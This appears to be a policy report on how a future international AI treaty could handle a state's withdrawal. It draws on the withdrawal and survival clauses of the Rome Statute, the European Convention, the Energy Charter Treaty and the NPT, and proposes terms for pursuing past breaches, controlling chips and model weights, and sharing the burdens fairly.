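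Investment treaties have a third kind of clause, which keeps the treaty applying for a fixed period after a state leaves. These treaties protect foreign investors, who can usually take the host state to arbitration. Under Article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investments, a state leaves one year after giving notice. The treaty then continues to apply for 20 years to investments made before the exit, including those made during the notice year (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Withdrawing from the Energy Charter Treaty*, 2022). ClientEarth, an environmental law group critical of the clause, reports in *Energy Charter Treaty Reform* that 85 per cent of such clauses in investment agreements are shorter, and that most last ten years or less.

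Investors have made good use of the protections that continue after a state leaves the Energy Charter Treaty. Italy left in 2016 and then faced at least seven claims worth more than $400 million in total, by ClientEarth's count. One came from Rockhopper, an oil company whose project was blocked by Italy's ban on offshore drilling. Investors have a financial motive to bring such claims, and national courts in many countries will enforce an arbitration award against a state's commercial assets. Neither is true of most complaints against Russia.

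The Energy Charter clause preserves liability for past conduct, but it also restricts a former member's future policy, because it protects investments made before withdrawal against what the state does afterward. An AI agreement could borrow the fixed period without that restriction, by giving inspectors a set number of years after withdrawal to open inquiries into earlier breaches.

### One breach under each clause

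Suppose a state joins an AI agreement on 1 January 2028. In May 2029 a laboratory there secretly trains a model using more computation than the agreement allows. The state gives notice on 1 October 2029 and leaves on 1 October 2030.

| Survival clause | Evidence surfaces in June 2030 | Evidence surfaces in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled on Article 127(2) | Inspectors can act, but must open an inquiry before 1 October | Too late, unless an inquiry already open covers the run |
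| Modelled on Article 58 | Inspectors can act, with no deadline | Inspectors can act, with no deadline |
| Ten-year period for opening inquiries | Inspectors can act until 1 October 2040 | Inspectors can act until 1 October 2040 |

In June 2030 the state is still a member, so inspectors can act under any of the clauses. Under the first clause, if the evidence arrived on 15 June, they would have 108 days to open a proceeding that qualified. If they had opened only a preliminary inquiry by the exit date, the state could argue, as the Philippines could have done, that it owed them no help.

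If the evidence surfaces in 2031, a clause modelled on Article 127(2) would give the agreement's institutions no power to investigate, even though the state committed the breach while it was a member. The state would escape investigation because it hid the breach for long enough. Other governments could still protest or impose sanctions. This gap matters much more for AI than for the crimes the Court tries, because a secret training run may well go unnoticed for years.

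Article 58 of the European Convention avoids the problem, but it sets no end date, so the state could face a new inquiry in 2060. A separate rule limits this by normally requiring applicants to complain within four months of the final decision in their own country's courts. If an AI agreement sets a similar deadline, it should run from the day the evidence surfaces, since a deadline that ran from the breach would reward states for hiding it.

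The best solution is probably to combine the two by covering every breach committed before the exit, as Article 58 does, but setting a last date for opening an inquiry. None of the AI drafts contains this combination. It is this report's own proposal, as are the more detailed terms below.

### Which acts to cover

A training run above the limit is the most obvious breach, but inspectors may find it easier to prove others, such as an undeclared cluster of chips, a refusal to admit inspectors or a false declaration. In the example, if the state had declared in January 2030 that no forbidden run had taken place, that signed and dated declaration would be a separate breach.

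An agreement could use this by requiring a closing declaration in the last month of membership. The departing state would list its large chip clusters and every training run above a set size since it joined. A government that had hidden the May 2029 run would have to admit it or commit a second breach by omitting it. If evidence of the run surfaced in 2031, it would also show that the state had lied in September 2030.

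The clause should hold a former member to the limits in force when it acted. Scher and colleagues expect to adjust their thresholds over time, and a state shouldn't have to answer in 2031 for a training run that was lawful in 2029.

Cases that span the exit date are harder to deal with. The European Court of Human Rights set out its approach in *Pivkina and Others v. Russia (dec.)* (2023). If police searched someone's home before the exit and a Russian court rejected the appeal afterwards, the date of the search counts, so a state can't avoid responsibility by dragging out the appeal. If a situation such as inhuman prison conditions continues past the exit, the Court can judge only the part before it. Detention is a partial exception. If a judge approved a period of detention before the exit, the Court can examine the whole period, including the part after the exit.

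Suppose a laboratory starts a 60-day run on 1 September 2030, a month before its state leaves the agreement, and the run will use 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations at a constant rate. Scher and colleagues' draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations. By the exit date the laboratory has done only 7.5 × 10²³, so it hasn't exceeded the limit if later operations don't count. The draft would still cover the run, because any run above 10²² operations needs approval and monitoring. An agreement with a single limit would need to ban *starting* a run that is planned to exceed it.

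### Who answers for a breach

The comparison with the International Criminal Court is weakest here. The Court tries individuals for crimes such as murder and torture, whereas a breach of an AI agreement may be a company exceeding a numerical limit. The breach might harm nobody directly, and the engineers involved may not know how much computation the whole project used.

The state is the natural party to hold responsible because it made the promise, but under general international law a state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does. If the agreement says only that the state "shall not conduct" forbidden runs, a former member could blame a private laboratory and deny involvement. The clause should therefore make the state responsible for any forbidden run on its territory, with lighter consequences if it discovered the run itself, stopped it and reported it. Without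 those lighter consequences, the state would have a strong reason to help a company hide a breach.

Companies become more important to enforcement once the state has left. A government outside the agreement can refuse to pay a penalty, but an AI company usually wants foreign customers, chips and data centres. The remaining members could restrict access to these for companies that don't cooperate with an inquiry. Each member would need domestic legislation to do this, and the restrictions would not work well against a company that sells only at home or to its own country's military.

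Individuals should probably answer only for knowingly ordering a forbidden run or for concealing one. Vaughan proposes sanctioning identifiable people behind Russia's violations, but only for large or repeated violations of the right to life or of the bans on torture and slavery, and only where Russia has failed to hold those people to account. Deliberately hiding a dangerous system from inspectors might be comparable to those violations, but training a model slightly over a limit isn't. The threat of sanctions could also make a manager less willing to sign a false declaration.

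### When an inquiry can open, and when it must end

In the Duterte case, much of the argument concerned what counts as a matter under consideration. An AI agreement can avoid this dispute by defining when an inquiry opens. This could be the day the inspectorate sends the state a written notice that identifies the suspected breach and the period it covers. The inspectorate could act on a member's complaint, its own monitoring or a whistleblower's report, but a tip it had received and not acted on would not open an inquiry.

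The agreement could also require the inspectorate to open a general review whenever a state gives notice of withdrawal. Even under a clause like Article 127(2), there would then always be a matter open on the exit date. This is worth doing because the state must still admit inspectors during the notice period. But it is a weak substitute for a proper survival clause, because a departing state would object, with some justice, that a review of everything makes the exit date meaningless.

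How long the inspectorate should have after the exit is a matter of judgement, because nobody knows how long secret training runs stay secret. One guide is how long the breach remains important. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train in 2029 would take about 4 × 10²¹ five years later. That is below the level at which their draft requires any approval, so anyone could then lawfully build an equivalent model. For a run a hundred times larger, the computation needed would take between eight and nine years to fall below that level.

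That suggests a period of about ten years, which is also near the upper end of what most investment treaties use. The figure is approximate, because the estimate might not hold for a decade and negotiators could lower the approval threshold as methods improve. But the reasoning still explains why an AI agreement needs a time limit for pursuing breaches when the Court's crimes have no statute of limitations. After 30 years, a technical breach may concern a model that by then runs on a phone, whereas a massacre is just as serious as when it happened.

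The inquiry itself also needs a deadline, which Article 127 lacks. Two years from the written notice would be reasonable for a question that turns mostly on records, with an extension if the state withholds them. The core of the clause might read:

> A Party that withdraws remains answerable for any breach it committed before its withdrawal took effect. The Inspectorate may open an inquiry into such a breach until ten years after that date. The withdrawing Party shall cooperate with the inquiry, whether it opened before or after that date.

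The last sentence settles the question of cooperation, which is still in doubt for the Philippines.

A former member might still try to escape the ten years by arguing that AI had fundamentally changed. The Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental changes of circumstances applies only in exceptional cases, according to the Energy Charter's *Sunset clause Article 47 of the ECT in relation to Article 62*. The state would have to show that the old circumstances were essential to its consent and that the change had radically transformed its obligations. Negotiators could make this even harder to argue by stating in the treaty that they expected rapid progress in AI.

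### Who keeps the evidence, and who decides

Evidence of a killing can survive in witnesses, graves and hospital records, and victims' families have strong reasons to preserve it. Evidence of a training run consists mostly of logs, chip inventories and electricity records, and the people who hold it may be the ones who broke the rules and can quickly delete it. Even a copy of the finished model may not be enough to establish a violation, because it doesn't record how many operations were used to train it. A laboratory could attribute a powerful model to better algorithms rather than extra computation.

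The inspectorate therefore needs to collect the evidence while the state is still a member and store it abroad. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips through the supply chain and monitoring electricity use, and much of that information could routinely be stored there. Training logs are more sensitive, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak secrets. A laboratory could instead give the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but the inspectorate could later use it to check whether the log it received was the original.

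A fingerprint doesn't help if the laboratory destroys the log or never recorded the run. The agreement could let judges draw conclusions against a state that fails to produce a log it had registered. If the run was never recorded, inspectors would have to depend on other records and on people. Whistleblowers may be the most likely source of evidence in 2031, and remaining members could promise them asylum in advance. All the records should be kept for at least as long as an inquiry can be opened, plus the time needed to finish it.

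An independent panel should judge a former member's past conduct, rather than the political council that runs the agreement, because the former member has no seat on the council and its rivals do. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, if China left, the Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States. The former member could appoint one of the panel's members. Russia lost its judge at the European Court of Human Rights when it left the Convention. This made no difference to Russia's government, which had stopped taking part, but a state willing to defend itself would have a legitimate complaint about losing its judge.

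States should accept the panel's authority by joining the agreement, not through a separate declaration they can cancel. Peru tried to withdraw its acceptance of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights while that court was hearing a case against it, and Rwanda did much the same at the African human rights court. Both courts refused to drop the cases, but a drafter can avoid the dispute. The panel must also have final authority to decide its own jurisdiction. In 2023 Russia passed a law stating that the European Convention on Human Rights had ceased to apply to it on 16 March 2022, six months before the date set by the European Court of Human Rights. The European Court held in *Pivkina* that national legislation could not reduce its jurisdiction.

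Russia's unpaid debts show that a ruling alone may achieve little. Vaughan's committee wants governments to use Russian state assets frozen abroad to compensate Ukraine, and to let their courts enforce the Court's awards where the law allows. The committee justifies using the assets by Russia's war of aggression, an argument that would not easily extend to a state that had exceeded a computing limit. An AI agreement could instead require each member to leave a deposit with the inspectorate, which would return it, less any penalties, when the ten years ended. The deposit could also pay for the inquiry, so the remaining members would not have to choose between funding an old case and funding current work.

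### Would strong survival terms keep states out?

The main objection is that a government will hesitate to join an agreement if it can still be held to account ten years after leaving. Research on treaty exit gives this some support. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that a right to leave works like insurance, because states are more willing to join, and to accept demanding terms, if they can get out when things go badly. Finke expects this to matter especially for AI, because governments may change their minds about its risks and benefits faster than in other fields. Finke refers readers to Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau's 2010 study for a full discussion of withdrawal terms as an incentive to join.

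But this research is mainly about whether and how easily a state can leave. A clause on past breaches only prevents a state from escaping the consequences of what it did as a member. The state can still leave and build whatever it likes afterwards. Helfer also recognised that easy exit makes a state's promise less valuable to the other parties, because the state can abandon it whenever it becomes inconvenient. A government deciding whether to give up a lead in AI would want to know that its rivals couldn't cheat, leave and keep the advantage, so a strong survival clause is a reason for it to join.

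Existing treaties offer only rough evidence of how survival clauses affect decisions to join or leave. The Rome Statute had 125 parties in September 2026 and the European Convention has 46, so survival clauses have not prevented wide membership. But we can't tell how many more states would have joined without them, and some governments may never have read the clause closely. The Energy Charter Treaty is clearer evidence that a survival clause can affect decisions about leaving. Baldon and Braoudakis (2022), lawyers writing for the Veblen Institute, describe its 20-year clause as one of the major arguments raised against a coordinated withdrawal by European states. The European Union and several of its members left anyway. Much of the resentment came from the clause's effect on future climate policy, which a clause limited to past breaches would not have.

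The objection is stronger from a state that intends to comply. Such a state might fear that rivals will use inquiries to harass it or steal its secrets, or that one of its companies will break the rules without its knowledge. Chad and Venezuela both accused the International Criminal Court of bias when they gave notice of withdrawal in July 2026, and a government that doubts their accusations could still fear bias against itself. A precise list of breaches, a fixed end date and an independent panel would reduce these fears. The deposit might add to them, and it is the first term to give up if negotiators need a concession.

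Negotiators could also offer a faster exit in return for longer accountability. With the four months' notice that Finke recommends, the state in the example would have left on 1 February 2030, and the evidence that surfaced in June would have come too late for a clause like Article 127(2). With a ten-year period for opening inquiries, an inquiry could still be opened. The state would be free of the training limit eight months sooner but would still have to explain what its laboratory did in May 2029.

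## Limiting the capabilities a state keeps after leaving

Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, a state that has left the International Criminal Court may still have to help with old cases, but the article doesn't limit what its army or police can do next. This omission does little harm, because belonging to the court doesn't add to a government's capacity for atrocities. An AI agreement, however, might well help its members get better at building AI. A state could follow every rule while it bought chips and trained engineers with the other members' help for years, then leave and use them for whatever the agreement forbade. An inquiry into past breaches would find nothing, because the state had complied with the agreement until it left.

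Governments have faced this problem with nuclear technology since 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. But a reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, and the engineers who run it learn skills that a weapons programme needs. In a fact sheet, the White House described countries that use the treaty's civilian benefits as a cover and leave once they have "sufficient technical expertise".

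### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* explains that Article X of the NPT sets a "supreme interests" test for leaving and requires three months' notice. Some draft AI agreements borrowed the test. The state must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council, but the article gives the Council no power to refuse or delay the exit. The article has no rule on the reactors, material and knowledge the state keeps.

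North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, it revoked what it called a "moratorium" on the 1993 withdrawal, citing hostile US policy and an IAEA resolution. It treated the exit as immediate because, by its own count, it had already served nearly all of the notice period.

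Most other governments counted a new three-month notice period and expected North Korea's withdrawal to take effect on 10 April. The Security Council did little in that time. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003), China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement, and on 8 April China stalled a statement criticising North Korea. The Council discussed the withdrawal on 9 April.

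North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after each test, and after the second it also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea has not done. More than two decades after the withdrawal, other parties still do not accept it as legally valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026). Ford writes in the *Fletcher Forum* that officials at treaty conferences kept North Korea's nameplate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would have implied that North Korea was still a party and discarding it would have implied that it had validly left.

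This dispute has not visibly affected the weapons programme, but it suggests that an AI agreement should let states revoke a notice of withdrawal and forbid them to suspend one. If suspension were allowed, a state could let all but the last day of its notice run during a quiet period, suspend it, and later leave with one day's warning. South Africa, The Gambia and Hungary revoked their notices to the International Criminal Court, so a later government that wanted to leave would have to start a new year of notice.

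A longer notice period might not have changed the outcome, because China and Russia objected to any Council involvement and could have maintained that objection for a year instead of three months.

### Safeguards that follow the item

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses "safeguards", a system of accounts and inspections, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but the standard safeguards agreement lasts only while the state is a party to the treaty. Leaving therefore also ends the state's general duty to admit inspectors, just when other governments most want to know what it is doing.

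An older kind of safeguards agreement covers particular items. When one country sells another a reactor, the buyer and the IAEA can agree to inspections of that reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it produces. This agreement is separate from the NPT, so the buyer's duty to accept inspections does not depend on membership of the treaty. Exporters in the Zangger Committee, which works out how to apply the treaty's export rule, require such an agreement before they sell listed items to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty. The committee's conditions, set out in a document of the NPT Review Conference (2000), also cover material that the buyer processes or uses in the facility receiving the import, so they apply to plutonium made from the buyer's own uranium in an imported reactor.

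The IAEA has for decades carried out inspections of this kind at particular reactors in India, Pakistan and Israel, three states that never joined the treaty. All three still built nuclear weapons, using facilities that the inspections did not cover. Item-based safeguards can keep an imported reactor out of a weapons programme, but they cannot stop a state from building weapons at other facilities.

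Some suppliers go further and reserve a right to take the goods back. Since 1978, US law has generally required two terms in nuclear cooperation agreements with states that are not recognised nuclear powers. The first keeps safeguards on whatever the United States supplied for as long as the buyer has it, even if the cooperation agreement ends. The second lets the United States demand the return of material and equipment, and of any plutonium made with them, if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

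The second term is hard to carry out because a reactor that has run for ten years is radioactive and set in concrete. The supplier could realistically recover only the fuel, and only if the buyer allowed it. The right still gives the supplier a legal ground for cutting off supplies.

A return clause would not have done much about North Korea, which itself built the reactor that made its plutonium. Iran could soon provide another test. On 23 November 2026 an Iranian member of parliament said that several bills on leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Parliament had by then been debating an exit for at least ten days, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported.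 A return clause could affect Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and its fuel, which Russia supplied, but not the centrifuges that Iran learned to make at home.

### Resolution 1887 and the conferences that followed

In September 2009 the UN Security Council tried to make such terms normal. All 15 members voted for resolution 1887, which has three paragraphs on withdrawal (UN Security Council, 2009).

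The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It encouraged exporters to secure the right to demand the return of what they supplied if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement, withdraws from it or fails to comply with it. It also urged them to require that safeguards continue on anything they had supplied before the buyer ended its agreement. These two export conditions cover nuclear material, equipment and the plutonium or enriched uranium made with them, but not expertise, which was the danger the White House had described.

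The words "encourages" and "urges" do not create duties. The Council can bind every UN member when it acts under Chapter VII of the Charter, but it chose not to here. Ford calls the resolution the only action anyone had taken on the withdrawal proposals of the time.

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it, and they have never agreed on more. The 2010 NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) recorded "divergent views" on how the right to withdraw relates to the rest of international law, and noted that "numerous States" thought suppliers could consider clauses on dismantling or return. Even that weak wording came from a part of the document for which only the conference's president was responsible.

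Resistance to tougher terms on withdrawal came mainly from states without nuclear weapons, especially in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) found that in 2010 they were not ready for such terms and that most states without nuclear weapons still expected more disarmament from the nuclear powers. The treaty lets five states keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament in good faith, and states that have seen little disarmament have no reason to make their own commitments harder to leave. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegate who aligned with the movement argued at the 2026 conference that non-proliferation gets its legitimacy from disarmament and must not restrict the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

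Supporters have continued to propose such limits. In *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024), eleven states that call themselves the Vienna Group of Ten proposed that everything a state acquired or developed for peaceful purposes as a member should stay restricted to peaceful use after it leaves. They included technology as well as equipment, and wanted "fallback safeguards" where the IAEA's no longer applied. The twelve states of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative made similar proposals in *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026). Their paragraph on return rights repeats the one from 2009 almost word for word, including the verb "encourage".

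The 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document, mainly because Iran and the United States disagreed over a sentence about Iran (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The next conference is in 2031.

| Measure | Force after a state leaves | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on all nuclear material | Ends with membership | North Korea expelled the inspectors shortly before its 2003 announcement |
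| Safeguards on particular items | Continues under a separate agreement | Has worked for decades in India, Pakistan and Israel, but only at the listed sites |
| Supplier's right of return | Binding if the supply agreement includes it | Untested against a state that has left the treaty |
| Resolution 1887 on return and continuing safeguards | Not binding | Depends on what each exporter negotiates |
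| Review-conference proposals | Not binding | No agreed text |
| Security Council sanctions | Binding on all UN members | North Korea kept its weapons |

The measures with the best record are those a buyer accepted to get something it wanted. Nobody has managed to add comparable duties after a state had decided to withdraw.

### What a state would take with it from an AI agreement

An AI programme depends on chips, trained models, data, methods and people. Exit terms can do a lot to limit the chips a departing state keeps, but very little to limit the methods and people it keeps.

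| Capability | What members can do before an exit | What they can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Register, inspect or host them abroad, or build in controls | Block new supplies; recover the rest only if the state lets them |
| Model weights | Keep them in guarded facilities and log copies | Ask for deletion, but not confirm it |
| Data | Keep shared data on other members' servers | Cut off new data |
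| Methods | Restrict some research and its publication | Nothing about what the state already knows |
| Skilled people | Offer work abroad | Offer work abroad |

Chips are the nearest equivalent to a reactor. They are expensive, few companies can make the best ones, and a large AI project needs thousands of them. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. Chips are much easier to send back than a reactor. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips would weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes and fill a large cargo plane about fifteen times. But they are also easier to hide, because they emit no radiation and two servers fit in a cupboard.

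A seller could reserve the right in its contract to demand the chips back, as the United States does for reactors. The state could instead move its chips into custody abroad during the notice period, which the 2025 draft includes in its certification duty. Both approaches depend on the state handing over the chips.

Continued inspection would leave the chips where they are. Following the model of item-based safeguards, the buyer could agree, in a contract separate from the AI treaty, to let inspectors visit the chips for as long as it owns them. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Companies might fear that these visits would expose their secrets. Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades under a duty to protect such information, and the safeguards rules in a collection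 by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) require the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The greater danger is that the former member stops admitting inspectors, as North Korea did. The other members would then know that it had breached the contract, but they could no longer inspect the chips.

Controls built into chips do not depend on a state admitting inspectors. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that monitor how a chip is used. Finke describes a stronger version, in which members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any member could halt development elsewhere by withholding its key. If the chips needed a new key every month, a former member's chips would stop working soon after it left. But the mechanism would have to resist a government that physically held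 the chips and had years to attack them.

Hosting a state's chips in another member's territory is simpler than finding and removing them after the state leaves. The state would own the chips and use them over a network, and the host would disconnect it when it withdrew. However, the host might also cut it off over an unrelated quarrel. The agreement could reduce this risk by spreading the chips among several hosts and allowing disconnection only on an independent inspectorate's order. Remaining members would also have to refuse to rent computing power to the former member, though a country outside the agreement could still offer it.

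Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are much harder to control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A state can let inspectors watch it erase copies of the weights, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists. Nuclear inspectors can compare the plutonium in a store with the amount a reactor should have produced, but there is no similar calculation for weights, because copying a file uses up no material.

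A former member could still download some models that exceed the training limit Scher and colleagues propose, because the developers have published the weights. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which puts both above the limit.

Unpublished weights are worth protecting before a member withdraws. Members could keep them in facilities where customers can use a model but not take it away, and could log every authorised copy. Limits on chips would also help, because a model needs chips to run. But Scher and colleagues' draft would leave a cluster of 16 H100s unmonitored, and those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the trillion-weight model just described. The limits would therefore restrict how many people a former member could serve with such a model, but would not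 prevent it from using the model.

**Data** has the same problem with copies, though some of it loses value as it ages. Members that pool medical records or scientific measurements could let each other run approved computations on them without sending the files. A state that left would keep the results but lose access to the underlying data.

**Methods and skilled people** cannot be taken back. An engineer who has learned how to train a large model efficiently will still know it after the state leaves. The Vienna Group's idea of restricting technology to peaceful use would at least make misuse unlawful, but nobody can inspect what a person remembers. The research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft could limit what people learn in the first place, and interviews and whistleblowers would help to check compliance. The restrictions would have to begin well before a state gave notice,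 and they would prevent a good deal of useful research.

Remaining members can compete to hire the departing state's AI experts. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan joined Russia in setting up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian work. AI companies could make better offers than the centre did. But the departing state might stop its experts from leaving, and an agreement that required other members to keep foreign engineers from going home would violate the engineers' basic rights.

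### How much time does removing chips buy?

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about what an H100 can do. In practice a training run uses perhaps 40 per cent of that capacity. Together the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the other members remove 90 per cent of the chips, the same run takes about 289 days. If better methods then halve the computation needed, the run takes about 145 days.

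| Chips the state keeps | Run of 10²⁶ operations | Same result with half the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 14 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 145 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 4 years |

Methods could improve that much quite soon. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, it halves in under eight months and drops to a tenth in about 25 months, so the state could produce an equivalent model in the original 29 days about two years after losing nine-tenths of its chips. The estimate may not hold, and a state cut off from foreign research might not keep up with it. But it suggests that removing chips would delay the state without disarming it.

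The bottom row of the table overstates the delay for the same reason. A state with 1,000 chips would do better to wait about two years for methods to improve and then train for eleven months. It would finish in a little under three years, rather than the almost eight it would need if it started training immediately.

The number of chips that must be removed also depends on the training run that members want to prevent. Scher and colleagues' draft sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size would take about seven hours on 100,000 chips and three days on 10,000, so removing 90 per cent of the chips would be almost pointless. It would take about five years on 16 chips, which helps to explain why the draft requires monitoring for any larger cluster.

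### What this means for a notice period

A notice period matters because of what inspectors and shippers can do before it ends, and it creates no delay of its own. If the state in the example still has all its chips on the last day, it is 29 days from a finished run, whether it gave four months' notice or a year's.

Moving the chips takes much less time than finding any that the state has not declared. To ship 90,000 in four months, the state would have to send away about 750 a day, or some 94 servers. If inspectors account for 90,000 and miss 10,000, the state can still finish in 289 days, the same as if the agreement had let it keep those 10,000. Four months might be long enough if a members' register has been accurate for years, but without one even a year could be too short.

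The other members also need time to react after the exit. Finke's fastest completed data centre took about four months to build. A former member that kept 100,000 chips would finish its run long before anyone could build a new facility in response. If it kept 10,000 chips and its methods did not improve, the others would have more than five months to spare. If the run took 145 days, they would have less than one month to spare. Members that wanted to stop the run instead of matching it would have until it finished to agree on sanctions. The Security Council could not agree on a statement about North Korea in 90 days.

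One remedy is to delay a withdrawal under the treaty until the notice period has ended and the inspectorate has confirmed that the chips are gone. A state that kept its chips would then remain a party and would be breaking the agreement by using them. This would give sanctions a firmer legal basis than the 2025 draft does.

A rival on the governing council could also abuse this requirement by refusing to confirm the removal, which would keep the state in the treaty indefinitely. The inspectorate should therefore decide instead of the council. If it doesn't respond within 60 days of the state declaring the removal complete, the removal should count as confirmed. Even then, the state might insist that it had left while everyone else insisted that it hadn't.

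### Terms that have to operate during membership

After a state leaves, the remaining members can still refuse to sell it chips, rent it computing power or share new data with it, because none of these measures needs its cooperation. Measures that require the state to open a building or hand over a machine may fail as soon as it refuses.

Those terms therefore have to take effect while the state still wants the benefits of membership. The state should register its chips and admit inspectors to the sites that hold them from its first day as a member. Sellers should write continuing inspection and rights of return into each contract before delivery, because they will have little bargaining power afterward. On-chip controls have to be built in before the chips leave the factory. Hosting has to begin before a state has built up a large stock at home, and members should cap that stock, because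 otherwise a state could accept hosted chips and still accumulate its own.

The same applies even more to model weights and methods. Once a state has had a copy of a model on its own servers for a day, no exit clause can undo the transfer. When deciding what to share, members should assume that any of them may leave and keep it.

If these terms work, members will have less to do during the notice period. A state whose chips are mostly in other countries can leave in four months without much danger, and inspectors can spend those months looking for undeclared hardware. If members put everything off until a state gives notice, they will have a few months to find, move and verify an entire industry's hardware, and the government may not cooperate.

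### Do such terms entrench the leading states?

A government without a chip industry has good reason to distrust this list. It would have to accept return clauses, foreign hosting and inspectors because it imports its chips. The United States designs most of the leading chips and China increasingly makes its own, so no supplier could recall their hardware. The terms would therefore restrict importers most, although they are the least able to build something catastrophic. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would also be the first members of the Executive Council.

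Existing models make the complaint stronger. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese companies would keep selling models trained with far more computation than the limit allows, and nobody else could lawfully train a competing model. A state that left could not catch up quickly either, because it would have given up its chips when it left.

Defenders of a limit on training can point out that it would apply to everyone, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement, and they suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining. These are real differences, but the nuclear powers also made promises, and at the 2026 review conference, according to Flatoff and Kimball, the five worked together to remove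 specific disarmament commitments from the draft document. A government that remembers this will want the benefits it is promised written into the binding text of an AI agreement rather than the preamble.

Several changes would make the terms fairer. The leading states could put their own chips under the same inspections first. The agreement could place hosting sites in countries that do not lead in AI, which would give those countries some leverage. It could also guarantee every member a minimum amount of computing power. Similarly, in Resolution 1887, the Council supported assurances of nuclear fuel so that countries would have less need to make their own.

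Sharing the leaders' model weights as well would reduce inequality the most, but it would also be the option that most undermines the exit terms, because a departing state could keep the copies. Giving states access to hosted models instead would leave them no copies to keep, but the leaders would still control the service. No version of the agreement can both give other countries full independence and prevent them from leaving with dangerous capabilities.

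These terms would constrain the leading states least if they left. The United States or China would keep its chip designers, more experienced AI engineers than any other member, and its factories unless it agreed to disable them. The only physical measure that would slow either of them much is keeping a large share of its chips in a country it does not control. A smaller state could reasonably refuse to have its own chips hosted abroad unless the United States and China accepted this measure, but neither government has shown any sign of agreeing to it.
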